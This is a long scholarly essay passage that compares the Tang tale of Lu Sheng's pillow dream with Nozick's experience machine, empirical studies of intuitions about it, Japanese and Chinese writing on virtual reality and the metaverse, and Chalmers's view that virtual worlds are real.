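Felipe De Brigard, then a graduate student at the University of North Carolina, reversed Nozick's question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man in a black jacket and sunglasses comes to your door on a Saturday morning. He apologises and explains that your brain is plugged into an experience machine and your whole life so far has been a computer program. De Brigard asks whether you would like the man to unplug you.

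De Brigard gave this scenario to students who had never studied philosophy, in three versions with 24 students each. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay in the machine. When he told them they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay, and when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half did.

De Brigard explained the results by status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes a well-known demonstration in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then let them swap. Only about 10% did. People tend to value a possible gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. On this account, Nozick's readers refuse the machine and De Brigard's students refuse reality because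 either change would take away the life they have. De Brigard (2025) still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter*.

The evidence for it is weaker than it looks. De Brigard didn't test Nozick's original scenario on his own students, so the comparison is between different groups in different experiments. The prison result, the one the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, proves very little, since a person can care about reality and still not want to live in prison. The Monaco version is harder to dismiss, but leaving the machine would also mean losing everyone the student knew.

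Weijers tried to remove status quo bias with a story about a stranger called Boris. Boris has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches, and nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good. Of 77 students, about 55% said the machine would be better for him, compared with 16% who would plug into Nozick's machine. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) breaks this rise of 40 percentage points into steps. Rewording the scenario to remove distractions added 16 points, making the choice for a stranger added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12. Status quo bias therefore accounts for at most 24 of the 40 points. Weijers concludes only that his scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

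Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that people could choose the machine for Boris and still value reality, as long as they valued a lot of extra pleasure more. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of 81 online participants chose the real life. But anyone who suspects that reality matters even slightly will choose the real life if Boris would be just as happy in it. Rowland also gave participants no way to answer that the two lives were equally good, though only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference.

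In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with two less outlandish offers, a pill that produces pleasant experiences and a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% the experience pill. It adds that the pill changes how people feel but lets them keep seeing the actual world, so they give up much less. Lü Weng's pillow is an ordinary household object, like a pill, but it shuts the user off from the world as completely as the machine's tank does.

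Later tests suggest that family and friends strongly affect whether people think they should enter the machine. Weijers asked 140 American adults online whether they should accept a permanent place in one, and 42% thought they should. In a version given to another 101 people, all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own. This time 68% thought they should accept, even though they would meet only improved copies of their family and friends inside. Lu Sheng also loses a large family when he wakes, and in Tang Xianzu's play he calls out for them.

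The scenario closest to Lu Sheng's waking is "The Trip to Reality", from Weijers's paper on intuitive biases. A philosopher at a conference learns that she is in an experience machine and takes a blue pill to see what is outside. Reality is slightly duller, and most of her friends and family either don't exist or are in machines themselves. She can stay, or take a red pill that sends her back with no memory of having left. Weijers says, from his own experience of presenting both scenarios, that far more people choose the machine here than in Nozick's version.

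Like the philosopher, Lu Sheng learns that a life he has already lived came from a device, so the reversed cases are closer to the tale than Nozick's original, in which the life in the machine hasn't started. But Lü Weng doesn't offer him a choice between the two lives, and Lu Sheng has already died of old age in the one inside the pillow. It isn't clear whether he would count his fifty years at court or his present life in a short coat as the status quo. If Lü Weng had offered him the pillow again, his answer would have shown whether his desires were really gone.

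Almost all these participants were students or online workers in English-speaking countries. *The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) is an exception, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as the first such study at a Chinese university. Inglis imagined a world in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces constant pleasure, like a heroin high, with no simulated life. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future to aim for.

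The result gives little idea of how Chinese readers would answer Nozick, and even less of how they would respond to the pillow, which offers a career and guarantees no pleasure. Inglis invented the new machine because, she argues, Nozick's is a poor test of hedonism, since it offers a rich life with many opportunities as well as pleasure. Her objection applies even more strongly to the pillow, which offers opportunities such as digging a canal.

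### Nagaishi and the people in headsets

The Japanese writer Nagaishi explicitly compared the tale to an experience machine around the end of 2017, in an essay for an issue of the magazine *PRANK!* on virtual and augmented reality. No Chinese author seems to have published the same comparison, though it is easy to make and a Chinese version may well exist.

Nagaishi thinks the point of the story is what Lu Sheng does after he wakes. In Shen's version, Lu Sheng goes off to live without his old desires, so he has no need of an experience machine. In Akutagawa's version, he wants to live all the more because life is a dream, and he thinks the dream must be made real. According to Nagaishi, the first attitude is that people can have whatever they want in dreams and needn't look for it in reality. The second is that a life counts as a life once somebody has lived it, wherever it took place. Nagaishi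 doesn't think either attitude is superior.

This description of Shen's Lu Sheng is not quite consistent. A man who thought he could have anything he wanted in a dream would have good reason to ask for the pillow again, unless he had stopped wanting what it provides.

Nagaishi doubts that the virtual reality of 2017 offered a dream in either sense. He cites journalists who called virtual reality news reports "immersive porn" because they stirred up viewers' existing feelings without giving any context. If a headset only amplifies what its users know, he says, it merely compensates them for reality.

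He finds a third attitude in a short story by the science-fiction writer Shibata Katsuie, which he calls a modern version of the Handan dream. The story is written as a dry ethnographic report on the Su, an invented people of southern Yunnan who wear virtual-reality headsets all their lives. They work as software developers, fall in love and hold their rituals in the virtual world, while attendants help them with eating and other bodily needs. The dead remain there as information, and the living go on talking to them. In one ritual, each person goes into a trance and describes part of a landscape aloud. The person who is the tree cries out when it sways and makes the sound of its falling leaves.

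One attendant is married to a Su man. At first she was frightened that the goats he saw in his head were not the goats she had touched. Later she decided that people everywhere only assume they are all seeing the same thing. Nagaishi bases his third attitude on this. Each of the Su lives in a single reality and respects other people's realities as something that can be reached only with help. Shen's Lu Sheng, by contrast, gives up the dream, and Akutagawa's tries to make it real. Nagaishi thinks the Su attitude also applies to people without headsets, since two Twitter users with different timelines already see different worlds. He argues that taking the headset off would not cure the loneliness of living in separate realities, and he advises people to keep their own Handan dreams without crushing anyone else's.

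If he is right, Nozick's demand for contact with reality is less simple than it sounds, because people would first have to agree on which reality they meant. But Shibata's story gives a reason not to go that far, because the Su can live in their own reality only while attendants outside it bring them food. Nozick told his readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines.

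## Whether the life inside the pillow is a dream, another world or virtual reality

Whether Lu Sheng's fifty years at court matter depends partly on where he spent them. When he wakes he asks whether it was a dream, and Lü Weng doesn't tell him. Nearly all modern readers have thought it was, but the tenth-century editors of the *Taiping guangji* seem to have thought otherwise. They had seven chapters of dreams, but they placed the tale among the stories of extraordinary persons and named it after Lü Weng.

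### The hole in the pillow

Itō finds this odd, because the editors' idea of a dream was very broad. The dream chapters hold 168 stories. All but three contain the word "dream", and in those three somebody falls asleep. Shen's tale has both a sleepy man and the word "dream".

The editors also included stories in these chapters in which dreams are more than illusions. In one story, Zheng Changtu dreams that attackers drag him out of the city to a stone bridge, where he loses a purple shoe. He wakes to find one shoe missing from beside his bed, and in the morning someone he sends to the bridge finds it there. In another, a man on his way home sees his wife at a party with strangers and throws a brick at them. Everything vanishes, and he learns that he had walked in on her dream.

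Itō compares the tale with two stories from the dream chapters that modern scholars usually group with it. In "The Maid with the Cherries", a candidate dozes off at a lecture and at once finds himself at the temple gate, looking at a maid with a basket of cherries. Years later in the dream, he has become a great man and collapses while bowing to a Buddha. He hears the lecturer ask why he doesn't get up, and finds himself in his old white gown with no attendants. The hero of "Shen Yazhi" naps at an inn and dreams that he is in the ancient state of Qin, where he marries the duke's daughter, who soon dies. He wakes halfway through saying goodbye to an official.

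Lu Sheng's journey begins and ends differently. He sees a hole grow large and bright and climbs through it. Itō finds similar openings in stories about people who visit other worlds while awake. In one, a woman pushes her husband into a cave, and he crawls for miles until he reaches a city brighter than the sun. In another, a well-digger more than a thousand feet down breaks through into a country with its own sun and moon. Lu Sheng also stays in the other world until he dies. Itō interprets his death as the end of his right to live there. On this reading, he has lived two lives, with time running separately in each. Unlike the two dreamers, he also has a guide, Lü Weng, who is awake beside him throughout.

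Shen had models for a world inside an object. In the official history of the Later Han, a market official named Fei Changfang sees an old medicine seller jump into a pot every evening when the market closes. Fei brings him wine and meat, and the next day the old man takes him into the pot. They find a splendid jade hall full of food and drink, finish their wine and come out again.

The *Youming lu*, a fifth-century collection, even has a story about a pillow, which belonged to the temple at Jiaohu and had a small crack in it. In the version preserved in the *Taiping guangji*, a merchant called Yang Lin comes to pray, and the temple shaman asks whether he would like a good marriage. Yang Lin enters the pillow through the crack and finds red towers and a Grand Commandant Zhao, who gives him his daughter in marriage. The couple have six children, and for decades Yang Lin never thinks of going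 home. Then suddenly, "as if waking from a dream", he is beside the pillow again, and he grieves for a long time.

In an older encyclopedia's version, the merchant is named Tang Lin and gets into some kind of trouble at court. The priest then brings him out, shows him the pillow and tells him that all those years took only a moment. Nobody sleeps or wakes in this version. The editors of the *Taiping guangji* filed Yang Lin's story under shamans, and Itō thinks this suggests they understood both pillow stories as being about the pillow's owner.

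### How strong the case is

The hole in the pillow is the best evidence that Lu Sheng visits another world. Shen has him enter through it, when he could have written "he dreamed that he went to the capital", which is roughly how the other two stories begin.

Itō also relies on the lack of scenery in Shen's account of the life inside the pillow. Visitors to another world normally notice their surroundings. The well-digger sees butterflies as big as fans, and even the candidate in "The Maid with the Cherries" notices the height of his aunt's gate and the colour of her sons' robes. Itō takes the lack of scenery to mean that the inside of the pillow is a parallel version of the real Tang. This evidence is weaker, because Shen wrote history for a living and might have described a dream in the same way.

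The story's place in the chapters on extraordinary persons is only weak evidence that the life inside the pillow is more than a dream. Those chapters are full of people with odd powers and no official position. One is a ragged Taoist who sells seeds for giant gourds and covers his ears, complaining about the noise of wind and water. The next year a flood carries off several hundred houses, and people see him floating past on a gourd, still complaining. Lü Weng would belong in these chapters whether his pillow gave Lu Sheng a dream or took him to another world, just as a story about a hypnotist could be filed under hypnotists even if all his patients were only dreaming.

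There is also a good deal of sleep in the tale, and the editors who kept it out of the dream chapters were reading a version with the phrase "in sleep" before Lu Sheng enters the hole. Itō follows the scholar Wang Meng'ou in thinking that Chen Han, who compiled an anthology late in the Tang, added the phrase when he revised the tale. If so, the phrase is not evidence of Shen's intention, but it does show that one Tang reader thought Lu Sheng was asleep. Itō points out in a note that another, Fang Qianli, mentioned the tale together with the dream journey of an ancient king.

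Itō allows that Shen himself may have meant a dream, but she studies how readers' understanding changed and doesn't try to settle what is in the pillow. If Shen was working from something like the Tang Lin version of the temple story, the hole was already there, and he added the drowsiness, the waking and Lu Sheng's question. Those additions would make a dream somewhat more likely than Itō's comparisons suggest, but Shen also kept the hole and gave Lü Weng a reply that doesn't confirm any interpretation.

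### From the pillow to the millet

Tang writers had named the tale after its pillow. In the eleventh century, the poet and statesman Wang Anshi wrote of a Handan dream of more than forty years and of yellow millet that was almost cooked. In the twelfth, Fan Chengda explained in a note to his poem "Handan Road" that Handan was where a man of old had dreamed the Yellow Millet Dream. His contemporary Hong Mai used the same name when he traced the tale, along with "The Maid with the Cherries" and "The Governor of Nanke", to an older story about a magician.

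Some Song poets still mentioned the pillow, but Itō sees a clear shift of attention to the millet. The millet measures time, which is what matters if the story is about how quickly a life passes. Lu Sheng is also the one who feels the difference between fifty years and an unfinished meal. As readers came to see the story as his, Lü Weng's pillow became less important, and they began to treat the space inside it as something Lu Sheng had imagined.

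The new name comes from the wording that Chen Han and the *Taiping guangji* share, which also includes the phrase "in sleep". Song readers may have called the story a dream partly because they read in their copies that Lu Sheng was sleeping.

### The ants' nest

"The Governor of Nanke", by Shen's younger contemporary Li Gongzuo, handles the question differently. Chunyu Fen, a dismissed army officer, gets drunk under an old tree. Messengers drive him into its hollow trunk, and he marries a princess and governs a province for many years. After her death the king grows suspicious of him and sends him home, where he sees his own body lying in bed and wakes.

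Chunyu Fen and his friends then dig under the tree. They find an ants' nest with two huge ants that the others attend, a second nest where his province was, and a small mound where he had buried his wife. He covers it all up, but a storm that night destroys the nest, fulfilling a prophecy made in the ant kingdom.

*Le rêve libéré de sa fonction oraculaire*, a 2023 chapter on Chinese dream stories, treats a discovery of this kind as the normal way for these stories to prove that a dream was true. The proof can be an object that turns up after waking or a fact the dreamer could not otherwise have known. The chapter contrasts Chunyu Fen's ants with Shen's tale and its rewritings, which offer no proof and so emphasize what the sleeper learns about an official career.

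Lu Sheng can tell from the uncooked millet how long he was away, but not where he went or whether the pillow was empty. He never looks into the hole in the pillow after he wakes, whereas Chunyu Fen goes looking for the hole he entered in his dream.

### Was the wife anyone?

The philosopher David Chalmers would probably disagree that Lu Sheng's life was unreal if it took place in an artificial world. *Reality+* (Chalmers, 2022) defines virtual reality as an immersive, interactive, computer-generated space. The pillow has no computer, but Chalmers also describes a dream world as "a sort of virtual world without a computer".

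His central claim is that virtual objects exist. A virtual sofa is a pattern of bits in a computer, just as an ordinary sofa is an arrangement of atoms. In his view both are real, and what happens in virtual reality really happens.

Two of Chalmers's examples resemble Lu Sheng's story. In an Indian tale, the sage Narada boasts to the god Vishnu that he has conquered illusion. He wakes as a woman called Sushila, with no memory of being Narada. Sushila marries a king and has eight sons, then loses all her sons and grandsons in a war. Vishnu appears and tells her that it is only an illusion, and Narada is himself again a moment after the conversation began. In the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, a boy puts on a helmet to play a game called *Roy: A Life Well Lived*. He lives fifty-five years as another man and dies, then comes out to hear his grandfather criticise his choices. Chalmers disagrees with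 Vishnu and thinks that Narada really lived as Sushila, and the boy as Roy. By the same reasoning, Lu Sheng really lived as a minister.

The Chinese philosopher Zhai Zhenming reached a similar position earlier. According to Wikipedia's *Philip Zhai*, he argued in a 1998 book that virtual reality taken to its logical extreme has the same standing as actual reality. Chen (2023), in *The Philosophical Basis of the Metaverse and Its Ethical Issues*, disagrees with him and argues that the real world comes first. Lü Weng's remark that human life is "also like this" seems closer to Zhai's view. The plot fits Chen's view better, because Lu Sheng can die inside the pillow and still wake at the inn, but if he had died at the inn, his life as chief minister would presumably have ended too.

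According to a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, Chalmers asks five questions to decide whether something is real: whether it exists at all, whether it has effects, whether it would still be there if nobody had it in mind, whether it is what it appears to be, and whether it is a genuine example of its kind. Lu Sheng's wife, a daughter of the Qinghe Cui clan, is a good test case for these questions.

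Lady Cui has effects, since she stops Lu Sheng from cutting his throat. She exists independently of his mind if her world was already in Lü Weng's pillow, but not if he dreamed her, which is Itō's question again. Chunyu Fen's princess existed whether or not he was asleep, but she fails a different test, because she seemed to be a woman and was an ant. Tang Xianzu's Miss Cui fails it too, because she is actually a donkey, but Shen gives his Lady Cui no other identity.

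It is harder to say whether Lady Cui was a genuine wife, because a wife has to be a person. Chalmers expects that good enough simulations could contain simulated people with simulated brains, who are born, grow old and die there. If Lady Cui was a person in this sense, Lu Sheng had a marriage, but if she only behaved like one, he spent fifty years with something like a video game character. Shen doesn't settle the question, because he reports what she does and never what she thinks, but he treats almost everyone in the tale that way.

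Whatever the answer is, it should apply to everyone else in the pillow too, though neither Lu Sheng nor Lü Weng mentions this. If the wife and five sons were people, they and Lu Sheng lost each other when he woke. But then the seven thousand Tibetan soldiers whose heads he took were also people, and he killed them. If none of them were people, he did no harm, but he also won no battle and had no sons.

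### Did he achieve anything?

Some of Lu Sheng's achievements could be real even if others are not. Juul (2019), in *Virtual Reality*, a reply to an earlier paper by Chalmers, summarises Chalmers's argument that a virtual calculator organised in the same way as an ordinary one really calculates, so it is a real calculator. Lu Sheng's last memorial to the throne is similar, because it is a piece of prose and would have been just as good if he had written it out again at the inn. But nobody outside the pillow could ship grain on the canal at Shanzhou, though it may have carried boats inside. His time as chief minister falls between these two cases, since he governed only if there were people there to govern.

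Juul objects that virtual reality always copies its source selectively, so even a very detailed virtual object leaves something out. *虚拟现实 vs 真实世界* ("Virtual Reality vs the Real World") similarly objects that virtual things lack matter and are therefore thinner to experience. Both points are hard to check against the pillow. Shen describes almost nothing of what Lu Sheng saw, but the missing details may have been present inside the pillow. Lu Sheng's terror when the officers come to arrest him doesn't seem any thinner than terror in waking life.

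An achievement also has to be one's own doing. Chalmers points out that users of interactive virtual worlds make real choices, whereas he takes Nozick's machine to follow a script. Lü Weng promised Lu Sheng glory and ease "as you wish", and if that meant Lu Sheng could not lose as a general, his victories were not much of an achievement. But Lu Sheng never wished for his two banishments, so perhaps Lü Weng arranged only the opportunities. One test would be whether Lu Sheng could still draft an edict after he woke. If he could, he had learned a skill in the pillow as well as the lesson about his desires.

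### The metaverse debate in China

Chinese writers argued intensely about virtual worlds in late 2021, after Facebook renamed itself Meta, but the tale played little part in the debate. In *元宇宙的前世今生* ("The Past and Present of the Metaverse"), the literary scholar Yan Feng (2021) defended the idea of the metaverse by giving it a long history. He argues that people have always imagined a universe beside the real one and wanted to enter it, and that the metaverse results when the two merge. Yan traces its beginnings to the first cave paintings.

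The ancestor he chooses from Chinese fiction is a magic mirror in the eighteenth-century novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. He calls the mirror a device for crossing over. He had already interpreted the whole novel in terms of virtual reality in *假作真时真亦假* (2020), where he argues that it treats the virtual as a basic part of the world and a way into reality. The mirror is an awkward choice for a defence of the metaverse. In the novel, a Taoist lends it to a lovesick young man and warns him to look only at the back, which shows a skull. He looks at the front, sees the woman he wants, enters the mirror to be with her again and again, and dies. Lü Weng's pillow would have been a safer example, because its user survives.

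Yan answers two criticisms. Some people object that nobody can eat braised pork in the metaverse, and he replies that they can work there and buy pork with their wages. Admirers of the science-fiction writer Liu Cixin fear that easy satisfaction will destroy the will to explore. The same magazine, 新民周刊 (*Xinmin Weekly*), printed Liu's warning that it would be a disaster if humanity built highly realistic virtual worlds before it became a spacefaring civilization. You Jianzhou, the researcher who had quoted the warning, thought it necessary but somewhat dramatic, because some people could enjoy virtual worlds while others kept building rockets.

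Yan says that people misread Liu, who regards virtual reality as necessary for space travel. In one of Liu's stories, vast numbers of people on Earth use it to keep an astronaut company in a crippled ship, and their sympathy pushes governments to build a better ship for the rescue. Yan's defence is reasonable, but the people in that story want something outside virtual reality. Liu warns about people who no longer want anything outside it, and Lu Sheng thinks of the inn as somewhere to return to only when he is about to be arrested.

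Later Chinese work has been more theoretical. Rui Bifeng and Sun Shuang (2024), in *虚拟即现实* ("Virtuality Is Reality"), deny that there is any purely objective world and argue that people have always lived in metaverses of their own making. Quan Yan (2024), in *为复浮生是梦中?* ("Is Life But a Dream?"), sets aside whether virtual objects exist and asks how the technology affects perception. Neither abstract mentions Lu Sheng.

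Explicit uses of the Yellow Millet Dream are rare, and Nagaishi's Japanese essay on headsets is the clearest. Writers who want an ancient Chinese precedent more often choose Zhuangzi, who dreamed he was a butterfly and woke unsure whether he was a butterfly dreaming it was Zhuangzi. Chalmers uses the butterfly story to ask whether anyone can know that they are not in a virtual world. Yan Zhansong (2025), in a conference paper in Moscow, takes it to mean that the virtual and the real are two forms of the same Dao, the source of all things, and hopes this view will make people less inclined to worship or fear virtual worlds. Yau Kwong Kin, a law student in Hong Kong, compared it with Nozick's machine in *The Experience Machine*. He concluded that plugging in would make no significant difference if Zhuangzi really held all things equal, and he preferred Aristotle to Zhuangzi.

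The butterfly suits these arguments because Zhuangzi cannot tell which of his two lives is the dream. Lu Sheng can tell once he wakes, because there is a witness beside him and a pot of millet on the fire. He still has to work out why he wanted the life inside the pillow.
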